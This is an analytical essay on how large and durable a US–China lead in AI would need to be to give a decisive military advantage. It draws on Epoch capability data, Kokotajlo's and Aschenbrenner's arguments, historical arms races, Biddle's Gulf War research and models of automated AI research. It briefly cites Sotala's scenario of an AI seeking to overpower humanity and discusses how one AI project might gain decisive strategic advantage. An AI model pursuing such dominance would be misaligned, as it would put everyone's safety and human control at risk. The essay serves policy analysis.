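# How large and durable an AI lead must be to give a decisive military advantage

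## What an AI lead is and when it would be decisive

An AI lead is one state's advantage over another in artificial intelligence. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind the United States, whose companies have built the most capable systems, and China, whose companies follow some months behind. The idea that such a lead could settle a conflict between them entered American policy debate in 2024. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in an essay that if AI progress suddenly accelerated, "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A few months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI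 Race*, 2026).

The political scientist James Fearon takes nearly the opposite view. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that even an enormous AI-driven advantage would not let a state safely invade a well-armed nuclear rival. Some of this disagreement is about facts nobody has yet, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by "lead" and "decisive".

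### The basic terms

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not. The state or bloc that has them is the leader, and the rival behind it is the follower. Outsiders can only rank the models they can test, so published estimates of the frontier may miss systems that companies have not released.

A lead in AI differs from a lead in bombers partly because a trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish the weights of their models (open-weight models), while others keep them secret and sell access (closed models). In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A follower can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.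 The spread of knowledge and technology from the leader to others by any route, including theft, is called diffusion.

AI is also unusual in that it can be used to design and improve AI systems, which is called automated AI research. If each generation speeds up work on the next, progress could accelerate through better algorithms alone, without more hardware. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. The usual milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would at least match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would be far beyond that. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this feedback are arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents, though they grant that future progress is highly uncertain.

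### Four ways to state a lead

Most people state an AI lead in time. This clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The research organisation Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Its data, which run to December 2025, show that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

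This figure is less certain than it looks, because companies release models weeks or months apart. A follower's model almost never has exactly the same score as an earlier American one, so the analyst has to choose which release to count from. The blogger scaling01 describes this problem in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers to compare smooth lines fitted to the scores. In Epoch's data, for example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi is therefore eight months behind if the analyst counts from GPT-5's release, or five if the analyst counts from Gemini's.

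The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are at one moment. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months in time and 8 index points in capability, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Months and points correspond only loosely. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take about seven months, not four.

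A lead can shrink in months while growing in capability. A follower seven months behind a frontier that rises 6 points a year, which is Epoch's rate for models that do not reason at length before answering, has a capability gap of 3.5 points. If the follower closes to five months behind while the frontier speeds up to 14 points a year, the gap grows to 5.8 points, even though the lead in months has fallen by more than a quarter. A burst of automated research would have the same effect on a larger scale, so knowing only that a follower is six months behind tells us very little.

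These points don't measure military capability. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarises Stanford University's AI Index, which found a 2.7% performance gap between the best American and Chinese models. A gap of 2.7% or 8 points doesn't show whether the better model could find a submarine that the other could not.

Computing power is a third measure of a lead, and for now it overstates the leader's advantage. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5.0 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 to train Kimi K2.5, released six months later. By these estimates, Grok took about 86 times as much compute, yet Kimi scored 148.2 and Grok 147.4. Epoch marks its Grok estimate as speculative, the error ranges of the two scores overlap, and Moonshot could draw on six more months of published research.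 Still, the extra compute gave xAI no visible lead in capability over a rival model released six months later. Chips also matter because they determine how many copies of a model a state can run.

The last measure of a lead is how much of a state's economy and armed forces actually uses the technology. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 aims for an "AI-first" force and that the Chinese military is looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems. Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue in *From Data to Victory* that the advantage worth racing for lies in the whole process of collecting data, building models and getting them into military systems, and not just in the model. A follower with slightly worse models in ten times as many units could be ahead on this measure. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes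 or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments may look at the same facts and each conclude that it is winning.

### What "decisive" means

A decisive military advantage is the ability to defeat or disarm a peer state with losses the leading state would accept, including any from nuclear retaliation. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give two conditions for superintelligence to provide this advantage. It must produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous jump in military capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects. It must also undermine the rival's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation.

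The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a similar term, "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means possessing "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. This is a much higher standard than a decisive military advantage, because a state might be able to disarm one rival and still be unable to dictate to the rest of the world or stop a defeated enemy from rebuilding. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) illustrates the scale with three achievements: automating nearly the whole economy, disarming every other military power without bloodshed, and preventing anyone else from developing superintelligence. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the standard changes over time, because a technology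 that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Winning a regional war, such as one over Taiwan, is a smaller achievement than either, because the loser keeps its government and its nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses "subnuclear dominance" for AI-based superiority that lets a state subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Such superiority would be valuable but might not decide even a regional war. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the side losing the conventional fight can raise the risk of nuclear use, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as the balance of forces.

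RAND, an American research organisation, uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. A state could have this advantage and still be unable to invade its rival.

Whether a lead is decisive also depends on what "defeat" requires. In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the far stronger United States failed to impose the government it wanted. The comparison is only partly apt, because remaking a country's politics is harder than disarming it, and a leader in AI might settle for disarmament. But none of those opponents had nuclear weapons.

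### Why nuclear retaliation sets the bar

A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, such as missiles on submarines at sea or on road-mobile launchers. A state that has one does not need to match its enemy in tanks, ships or output. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and a tiny economy, but Fearon judges that its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a state that size would have been close to helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power.

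Economic growth therefore does not lead to conquest the way it once did. Fearon argues that an AI-driven boom, however large, would give no meaningful military advantage in taking territory from a nuclear-armed adversary. To gain that advantage, the leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons before they could be launched or build a near-perfect defence against them. He thinks both unlikely. Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility more seriously and suggest that AI might reveal submarines, creating a "transparent ocean", or pinpoint mobile launchers. A later section covers the arithmetic of how many warheads would have to survive and how hard it is to stop the rest.

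pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, breaks deterrence down into assumptions, any of which could fail. Leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation. The weapons must survive the first blow. The damage must hurt the attacker in a way the attacker cares about, which shelters or missile defences might prevent. This is a wider set of targets than the weapons themselves, and a strike on the leadership alone might be enough in some cases.

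How much damage is acceptable depends on who is deciding. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China and still be unwilling to risk a major American city. Damage to the enemy can also be unacceptable. pimpale recalls that Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths in a preventive war on the Soviet Union, even when American nuclear superiority was overwhelming. pimpale therefore includes "plausible political will" in the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. The phrase "at a cost the leader would accept" serves the same purpose in the definition of a decisive military advantage.

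Sotala argues that where attack is easier than defence, a modest superiority in one crucial field, such as biological warfare, might be enough for a decisive advantage. But his scenario concerns an AI that wants to overpower humanity and cannot be infected. A government would also have to weigh the risk of infecting its own citizens, as his remarks on weapons that cannot be aimed selectively imply.

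### The condition a lead has to meet

Even a capability that could overcome nuclear retaliation takes time to build and use, and the follower is not standing still. With everything in months, a rough accounting looks like this:

L + W − E ≥ C + U

L is the initial lead in clock time. W is whatever widens it, above all automated AI research. E is whatever erodes it: theft, distillation, open models, the follower's own research, and sabotage. C is the conversion time from a research result to a military capability in use at scale. U is the time needed to use that capability once it exists.

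Suppose the lead starts at seven months, Epoch's average. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that converting the AI into a military capability takes 24 months, using that capability takes three, and leaks shorten the lead by three. Automated research then has to add at least 23 months to the lead, or the follower will have the same AI before the leader has finished. Anyone who thinks a lead of months is enough has to believe that automated research will add a lot to it, that conversion will be very fast, or both. Sceptics doubt that conversion will be fast and that leaks will be small. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production processes and thousands of decisions inside a military bureaucracy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that military strength may depend mainly on large numbers of weapons, and that slow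 progress in robotics would hold back their production. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, questions whether breakthroughs in American laboratories turn into durable, exclusive military advantage at all.

The accounting is crude in two ways. First, it treats the contest as over once the follower has equally good AI. The follower still needs its own conversion time, which gives the leader some extra time, but it may only need a countermeasure, and hiding launchers can be quicker than learning to find them. Second, the terms affect one another. A leader with much better AI might design and build weapons faster, which shortens C, and a rival that sees the gap growing has more reason to steal or sabotage, which raises E.

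The inequality covers how long a lead lasts but not its size, which is how far ahead the leader is at any moment. A lead can be large without lasting, or last without being large. The American lead averaged about seven months over three years, but it was too small to give the United States the means to disarm China. In the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner describes, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, but that huge gap might not last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes a stronger claim, that past some point the leader could keep or extend its advantage indefinitely. A decisive military advantage requires a gap large enough to defeat a second-strike force and a lead long enough to turn that gap into working weapons.

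The following sections discuss each term in turn. The first covers L and the historical record, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has used to argue how many years of lead are enough.

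## How many years of technological lead have decided past contests

In the blog post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) estimates that a decisive lead is 30 years at the industrial era's pace of progress, or between four months and three years at the pace he thinks AI could bring. He is responding to the argument that no single project could take over the world unless AI arrived in a sudden jump. On that view, if progress were gradual and many groups shared in it, rivals would always be close behind and could combine against the leader. Kokotajlo accepts the premise of gradual progress but argues that one project could still get far enough ahead.

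### Thirty years, sped up

The argument has three premises:

1. Several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.
2. AI may make the future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", a forecast he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.
3. A lead is worth the amount of progress that fits into it, so at those speeds a lead of 3 years or 0.3 years would do what 30 years would have done before.

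He concludes that there is at least a 30% chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, but says his argument is by analogy and is at best one among many.

To make the first premise more precise, he borrows Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above both Poland and the entire world of 1910. As evidence, he says that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that fighter planes could shoot down planes from 30 years earlier until they ran out of ammunition. He adds that small, advanced nations repeatedly beat much larger empires, and that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it.

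No state actually got 30 years ahead of all the others, so Kokotajlo also has to explain how an AI project could get the equivalent. In his model, every project can use whatever anyone publishes, plus the innovations it has kept secret itself. A project that invents slightly faster than its nearest competitor builds up a bigger secret stock, and the gap between them grows, even though the rest of the world together invents much more. He assumes that leaks and spying won't speed up as much as research does, and that investors will go on funding a project that has little to sell. He also thinks rivals would struggle to pool their research, because AI progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. (Kokotajlo later corrected part of this reasoning, which the next section covers.)

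One of his figures doesn't follow from his premises. He describes a project whose one-year lead shrinks to six months, and says those six months would be like 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. He may have meant that progress would have accelerated further by then, but the difference matters because a five-year lead is far below his own threshold. For six months to equal 30 years, progress would have to be 60 times as fast. For seven months, the average American lead over Chinese models since 2023, it would have to be about 51 times as fast.

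### Would a 1939 army have conquered 1910?

The main objection to the first premise is that Germany would have run out of fuel and other supplies, even though its tanks would have beaten anything they met. Germany in 1939 depended on foreign trade, and until 1941 it bought materials from the Soviet Union that the Russia of 1910 could not have provided. It started the war without large reserves of fuel or munitions, and the factories of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality to replace what the army used up.

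Defenders of the comparison reply that Germany could have overrun Western Europe before its stocks ran out, or spent a year or two rebuilding its economy around what was available in 1910. Neither side seems to have worked out the quantities. But a pause to rebuild would have given other countries time to study captured equipment and build defences, which would have shrunk the army's technological lead while it waited for fuel.

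Kokotajlo's naval and air examples have a similar weakness, because they compare single weapons rather than whole wars. A modern ship might sink an entire older fleet, but it would still need fuel, ports, spare parts, and troops to occupy anything. The colonial conquests are better evidence, since they were wars that ended in one side ruling the other. However, the losers could not threaten the winners' cities, and most were not industrial states.

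More recent wars show that a large lead can win battles without winning the war. Most of the serious weapons in Afghanistan in 2001 were left over from the Soviet war that ended in 1989, yet the American lead did not keep the Taliban out of power. In June 2026 CNAS wrote that the United States was "by every metric far more powerful than Iran" but had not achieved its war objectives. Iranian attacks had destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and the regime still had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz.

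### How long rivals have taken to catch up

Leads between serious rivals have been much shorter than 30 years. Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, the battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, in December 1906, and Germany commissioned its first equivalent in October 1909. British tanks first went into battle in September 1916, and German-built tanks followed in March 1918. The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957, about 15 months before an American one flew its full range. The United States tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so three years later.

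Bostrom's *Superintelligence* tabulates several such races. Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816–2023* records when each country's military or police adopted each of 29 arms technologies, which would allow a much fuller count.

In all four cases the follower had the technology within three years, and none of the leads was enough by itself to disarm the other side. Kokotajlo's threshold is about ten times longer than any of these leads. It rests on imagining armies from different decades fighting each other, because no great power has ever been 30 years ahead of all its peers.

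### The atomic monopoly

The atomic bomb suggests that a lead of a few years may not be decisive even with a very powerful weapon. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For those 49 months, only the United States had the most destructive weapon yet made, but it did not use the bomb to impose its terms on the Soviet Union.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. Declassified American figures put the stockpile at nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Most had a yield of around 20 kilotons, equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT. The hydrogen device of 1952 was about 500 times as powerful.

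The bombs also had to reach their targets in propeller-driven B-29s and later B-36s, which were slower than the jet fighters that entered service in the late 1940s. Some people doubt that even one would have got through, though that may be too pessimistic. Still, a few dozen bombs, with some lost on the way, were unlikely to cripple a country that had kept fighting after Germany occupied much of its best industrial land. The Soviet army could also have retaliated by marching into Western Europe.

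While the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union established communist governments across Eastern Europe and, in June 1948, blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States responded with an airlift.

In the earlier inequality, the lead was 49 months and the conversion time was longer. The United States had the research result in 1945, but it had only about 300 bombs in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. If the monopoly had lasted ten years, the United States might have been able to disarm the Soviet Union, although its leaders would still have had to be willing to kill on the scale required. The case therefore shows only that a four-year lead was too short given how fast the United States could build bombs and bombers.

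Kokotajlo uses the same episode to support his assumption about leaks. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still did not have a bomb until four years after the United States. This suggests that a lead can survive espionage, but the United States could not do much with those four years.

The analogy with AI is doubtful because workers had to make each bomb, whereas a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as it has computers for. An AI system that is good at hacking could therefore be used on a large scale soon after it is trained. But if an AI system designs a better missile interceptor, somebody still has to build thousands of them, which is closer to the position of the United States in 1945.

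### The Gulf War as a picture of a generation's lead

*The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a war decided by a technological lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition led by the United States drove it out of Kuwait in a ground war that lasted 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, citing its guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. He gives the coalition's dead as 292, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and its tank losses as 31, against more than 3,000.

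Aschenbrenner then says that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be equally decisive. His conversion is much the same as Kokotajlo's. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is more than ten times the normal pace. At ten times the normal pace, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two to three years.

His more famous claim, that a lead of months could be decisive, depends instead on a rapid intelligence explosion. He thinks the first superhuman systems might be decisive even before they are widely deployed. His examples are hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and new biological weapons. The Gulf War isn't evidence for any of these, because the coalition won with equipment it had spent years building and training to use.

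The Gulf War also differs from a war between great powers because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be decisive even against a nuclear deterrent, but the Gulf War provides no evidence for this.

### What Biddle found about the same war

In *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996), a study of why the coalition lost so few people, the defence analyst Stephen Biddle counts 240 coalition dead among 795,000 troops. That is fewer than one in 3,000, and less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967. Biddle also finds that the two sides were often about equal in number in the important battles, but that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole, contrary to Aschenbrenner's later account that it barely matched them or was outnumbered.

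The low losses are hard to attribute to better equipment, because units with older equipment did not suffer more. The US Marines mostly had M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, without the thermal sights, larger guns or composite armour of the Army's M1A1s, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. Biddle accepts that very advanced aircraft protected the Marines. He also points to the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, where American units with M1A1s have fought hundreds of practice battles against a well-drilled force simulating Iraq's T-72 tanks and have almost always lost.

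Biddle attributes the outcome to Iraqi mistakes that the Americans could exploit with their new technology. Even the elite Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. Attackers could see the piles from thousands of metres away, and the sand did not stop shells. Iraqi outposts failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. After weeks of bombing, many crews had left their tanks for air raid shelters, so some of the first tanks the Americans hit were probably empty.

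He tested this on the Battle of 73 Easting, in which American cavalry with 68 armoured vehicles destroyed a Republican Guard brigade and lost one vehicle to Iraqi fire. Analysts had recorded the battle in unusual detail, and the US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses simulated it repeatedly on a computer, changing one or two conditions each time.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
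|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Exposed positions and no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | None | Almost 50 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Exposed positions | About 2 |
| Air supremacy only | Exposed positions | 39 |
| Air supremacy only | Exposed positions and no warning | 16 |
| Neither | Exposed positions and no warning | 40 |
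| Both, but a badly spread-out American advance | Exposed positions and no warning | More than 25 |

With the same technology, American losses ranged from two vehicles to almost 50, depending on how well each side fought. When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, they lost about 30 vehicles instead of 86. Technology still mattered a great deal. Against Iraqis who made both mistakes, taking away the thermal sights and the air supremacy raised American losses from two to 40. Against the full set of American equipment, one serious mistake was enough to ruin the defence, so an army facing a much more advanced opponent has to fight almost without mistakes.

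These are simulations of one battle in a desert, and Biddle says that simulation isn't reality. The political scientist Daryl Press disputed his explanation. He thought the coalition's skill and its technology would each have been enough to win without the other, citing a battle as evidence for each. At Burqan, poorly equipped Marines beat an Iraqi attack without losses. At Wadi al-Batin, American tanks won at close range, where the Iraqis should have had a better chance.

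Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks together scored only four to 11 hits from point-blank range, so their crews had little skill, but they still destroyed four M1A1s.

Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions, since Press wanted to explain why the coalition won so easily and Biddle wanted to explain why it lost so few people. Biddle agrees that Israel's superior skill was enough for a one-sided victory in 1967, without the technology of 1991. So an army that fights much better than its opponent can win decisively with little or no generational lead. But a decisive military advantage requires winning with losses the leading side would accept, and Biddle's evidence is more relevant to that.

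### Years of lead and skill in using them

Biddle extended the argument to the whole twentieth century in *Military Power* (2006). He found that the usual resource-based measures of military strength predict the results of wars no better than a coin flip. They leave out force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its equipment.

Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* that the armies that have survived modern firepower since 1918 have used what he calls the modern system. They stay under cover, spread out, move in small independent units, and use infantry, tanks and artillery together. Weapons have become much more lethal since then, and the gap between armies that can fight this way and armies that can't has grown. But the results of battles between two armies that can fight this way have changed surprisingly little.

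The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2018) explains that Biddle separates two kinds of theory about military technology. Systemic theories ask how an invention changes war for everybody, as the machine gun did by favouring defenders. Dyadic theories ask what advantage one side's equipment gives it over the other's. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both make dyadic arguments, and they measure the gap in years. Biddle's Gulf War study instead removes a particular piece of equipment and counts the extra losses. This doesn't give a lead in years, but it shows why such a figure can mislead, because the coalition's lead was the same in every row of the table where it kept all its equipment.

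This evidence suggests that a lead of 20 or 30 years is devastating against an army that fights badly but much less reliable against one that fights well. Nobody knows how well China would fight, since it has not fought a major war since 1979. AI might also supply some of the skill by planning operations or training crews, in which case a lead in AI would partly be a lead in force employment. We can't infer from the 1991 war how much skill AI would add.

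*Military Power* leaves out naval war, strategic bombing and weapons of mass destruction, and in the earlier article Biddle allows that future weapons could change the dynamics of battle. His findings are a strong reason to doubt that a better-equipped army would easily defeat a competent one on land, but they are little help in judging whether AI could find submarines or disable missile launchers.

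### Which parts of the lead shrink

To make military progress, a country has to research, design and test a weapon, build factories, produce the weapon in quantity, train people to use it and change how its army fights. Kokotajlo's third premise treats 30 years of this as one process that AI could run 10 or 100 times faster, but the required lead shrinks in proportion only if all of these steps speed up together.

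Suppose that AI speeds up a share *s* of those 30 years by a factor of *k*, and the remaining steps take as long as before. The time needed for 30 years' worth of progress is then

30 × (*s*/*k* + 1 − *s*) years.

If everything speeds up tenfold, the required lead shrinks from 30 years to Kokotajlo's figure of 3. If 90% of the work goes 100 times faster and 10% doesn't change, the required lead is about 3.3 years, more than ten times his 0.3 years for a hundredfold speedup of everything. If only half the work speeds up, it is about 15 years, and speeding up research further barely reduces it. The formula is rough, since armies can do some steps at the same time and may not need the full 30 years, but as the speedup grows, the slow steps soon take up most of the time.

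Aschenbrenner answers that AI would speed up the slow steps too. He expects robots to automate labour, and robot factories to multiply and produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones, though he grants that "many frictions" could slow things down. If he is right about the factories, *s* is close to 1 and a lead of two or three years might be worth a generation. But building the factories would use up part of the lead. A later section covers how long the physical and organisational steps take today.

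The required lead therefore depends on the weapon. For hacking, where nearly all the work is software, a large enough speed-up could turn a lead of months into the equivalent of decades. For submarine detection or missile defence, the leader has to build and deploy a great deal of hardware, which can take years. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not build enough of them in that time to gain a decisive advantage.

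## How automated AI research changes the size of a lead

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explains a mistake in his earlier argument that a gradual AI boom could still give one project a decisive lead. He had confused the number of ideas a project keeps secret with the time a rival needs to catch up. When research speeds up, a project can have more secret ideas even though its rivals need less time to catch up.

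### Two cars on a ramp

His corrected argument keeps the original post's toy model, in which projects either publish their ideas or hoard them. Rivals can discover hoarded ideas independently, and the more ideas a project has access to, the faster it finds new ones.

If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leading project has more ideas to build on, so it finds new ones faster and the gap in ideas widens. But the follower goes through the same stages at the same speed, only later. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is still three seconds behind when both are on the highway.

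If the leading project produces only 10% of its new ideas and gets the rest from published research, most of the acceleration helps its followers too. The leader's advantage in ideas still grows slightly, but its advantage in time shrinks dramatically. For example, a leader that is 3,000 ideas ahead of a follower gaining 1,000 a year, nearly all of them public, has a three-year lead. If public research becomes ten times as fast, the follower covers the same 3,000 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a stock of 30,000 secret ideas. Kokotajlo says that this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century.

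Kokotajlo concluded that gradual, widely shared progress makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely, which is nearly the opposite of his original argument. A commenter then asked whether the gap in ideas might matter more than the gap in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that a better model would perhaps use the gap in ideas. This weakens his correction but doesn't restore the original argument. In the example, the lead falls from three years to 0.3 years, and the lead he thinks a project needs falls from 30 years to three, so the leader has a tenth of what it needs both before and after the acceleration.

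The correction matters less for a state than for a company. Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had borrowed, agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted only that a smaller entity such as a corporation could do it. A state's lead includes every idea that its companies share with each other but not with the rival, so less of its progress comes from ideas the rival also has. Kokotajlo guesses that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year AI boom would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

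Automated research could also reduce how much rivals benefit from a company's progress, if the company's own AI systems do most of its research and it publishes little. That brings the contest closer to the case in which every company keeps its research secret, where the lead in months stays constant unless something else makes it grow.

### When the lead in months grows

The condition is easiest to see by looking at capability levels instead of dates. Let S be some level of capability, and let L(S) be the time between the leader reaching that level and the follower reaching it. If v is the speed at which each side improves when it is at level S, then a small step upwards takes the leader 1/v_leader and the follower 1/v_follower, and the lead changes by the difference:

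dL/dS = 1/v_follower(S) − 1/v_leader(S)

The lead in months grows only if the follower takes longer to pass through a given capability level than the leader did. A leader that is improving faster today may be doing so only because it is further along, so its faster pace doesn't mean the lead is growing. The capability gap on any date is roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the lead in months, so the gap can grow while the lead shrinks.

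A follower may progress more slowly than the leader did at the same level of capability because it has fewer chips or less skilled researchers, or because the leader has kept its methods secret. It may progress faster because it can read published work, train on the leader's outputs or skip experiments that the leader has shown don't work. A later section covers how long followers take.

Suppose a leader's software doubles in quality every month for six months. A follower starts three months later and, because it has fewer chips, needs two months for each doubling. The follower takes twelve months to complete the same six doublings, so the lead grows from three months to nine. When the leader finishes, its software is about 23 times as good as the follower's.

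That is a big gap, but it adds only six months to the lead. In the illustration in the first section, automated research had to add 23 months so that the leader could finish building and using a weapon before the follower had equally good AI. For the same six doublings to add that much, the follower would have to take 29 months to make the progress the leader made in six. It would be almost five times slower at every level, probably because it could not automate its own research on a similar scale. A difference in chips might slow the follower that much, but xAI's estimated 86-fold advantage in training compute over Moonshot produced no visible lead in capability.

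### What the same three months are worth

If AI systems double in quality every d months, a lead of L months gives a gap of

2^(L/d).

If AI systems become twice as good every six months, a three-month lead makes the leader's systems about 1.4 times as good as the follower's. If that doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes them eight times as good. Even if the lead shrank from three months to two weeks during this speed-up, the leader's systems would still be about 1.4 times as good.

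Both doubling times come from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They estimate that the efficiency of AI software, or how much it can do on the same chips, currently doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between estimates of eight months for training models and about four months for running them. Once AI can do all of the research, they think the doubling time might fall to a month or two, which they call a ballpark figure. They count an improvement in quality as a doubling if it raises the AI's total intellectual output as much as doubling the efficiency would.

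An eightfold lead in algorithms may be smaller than it sounds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and it assumes that better algorithms count the same as more compute. By this rough conversion, a doubling is worth about 4.5 points and an eightfold gap about 13.5. Scores have recently risen by 14 points a year. If progress were so rapid that algorithms became twice as good every month, a three-month lead would be worth about as much as a one-year lead today, and a seven-month lead would be worth a little over two years.

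A gap that size could matter a great deal in hacking, but it is far smaller than the 20 to 30 years that Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner use as their historical benchmark. Anyone who thinks a three-month lead would be decisive must therefore assume that progress is faster than one doubling a month, or that a small amount of AI progress produces a large amount of military progress.

### The software intelligence explosion

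Progress could become that fast if it kept accelerating after AI took over the research. Eth and Davidson start from the point at which AI systems can do every task involved in improving AI software. Training a model takes much more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company with enough chips to train a frontier model can then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies on them. They expect that this could rise to many millions within a few years. The first systems might need a lot of computing power to match a human expert, but efficiency gains would soon reduce the amount needed. The copies improve the software, which lets the same chips do more research and improve the software further.

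But each improvement is harder to find than the last, which slows progress. Eth and Davidson compare the two effects using an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. In their example, two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

- If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows down, or "fizzles".
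- If the next doubling takes three papers and the one after that takes 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress keeps accelerating, and if nothing changed it would become infinite after eight months.

When AI does the research, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. Progress therefore accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Economists express this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doublings get shorter if r is above 1. Physical limits would eventually end the acceleration, but nobody knows how far away they are.

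Small differences in r have very large effects on a lead. The table below applies this rule to a leader whose first doubling takes 30 days and a follower that automates its research 90 days later. Both have the same chips and r, so the follower stays 90 days behind.

| Returns to research (r) | Gap on day 90 | Gap on day 150 | Gap on day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 5-fold | About 3-fold | Less than 2-fold |
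| 1.0 | 8-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| 1.4 | About 15-fold | More than 600-fold | No finite value after day 167 |

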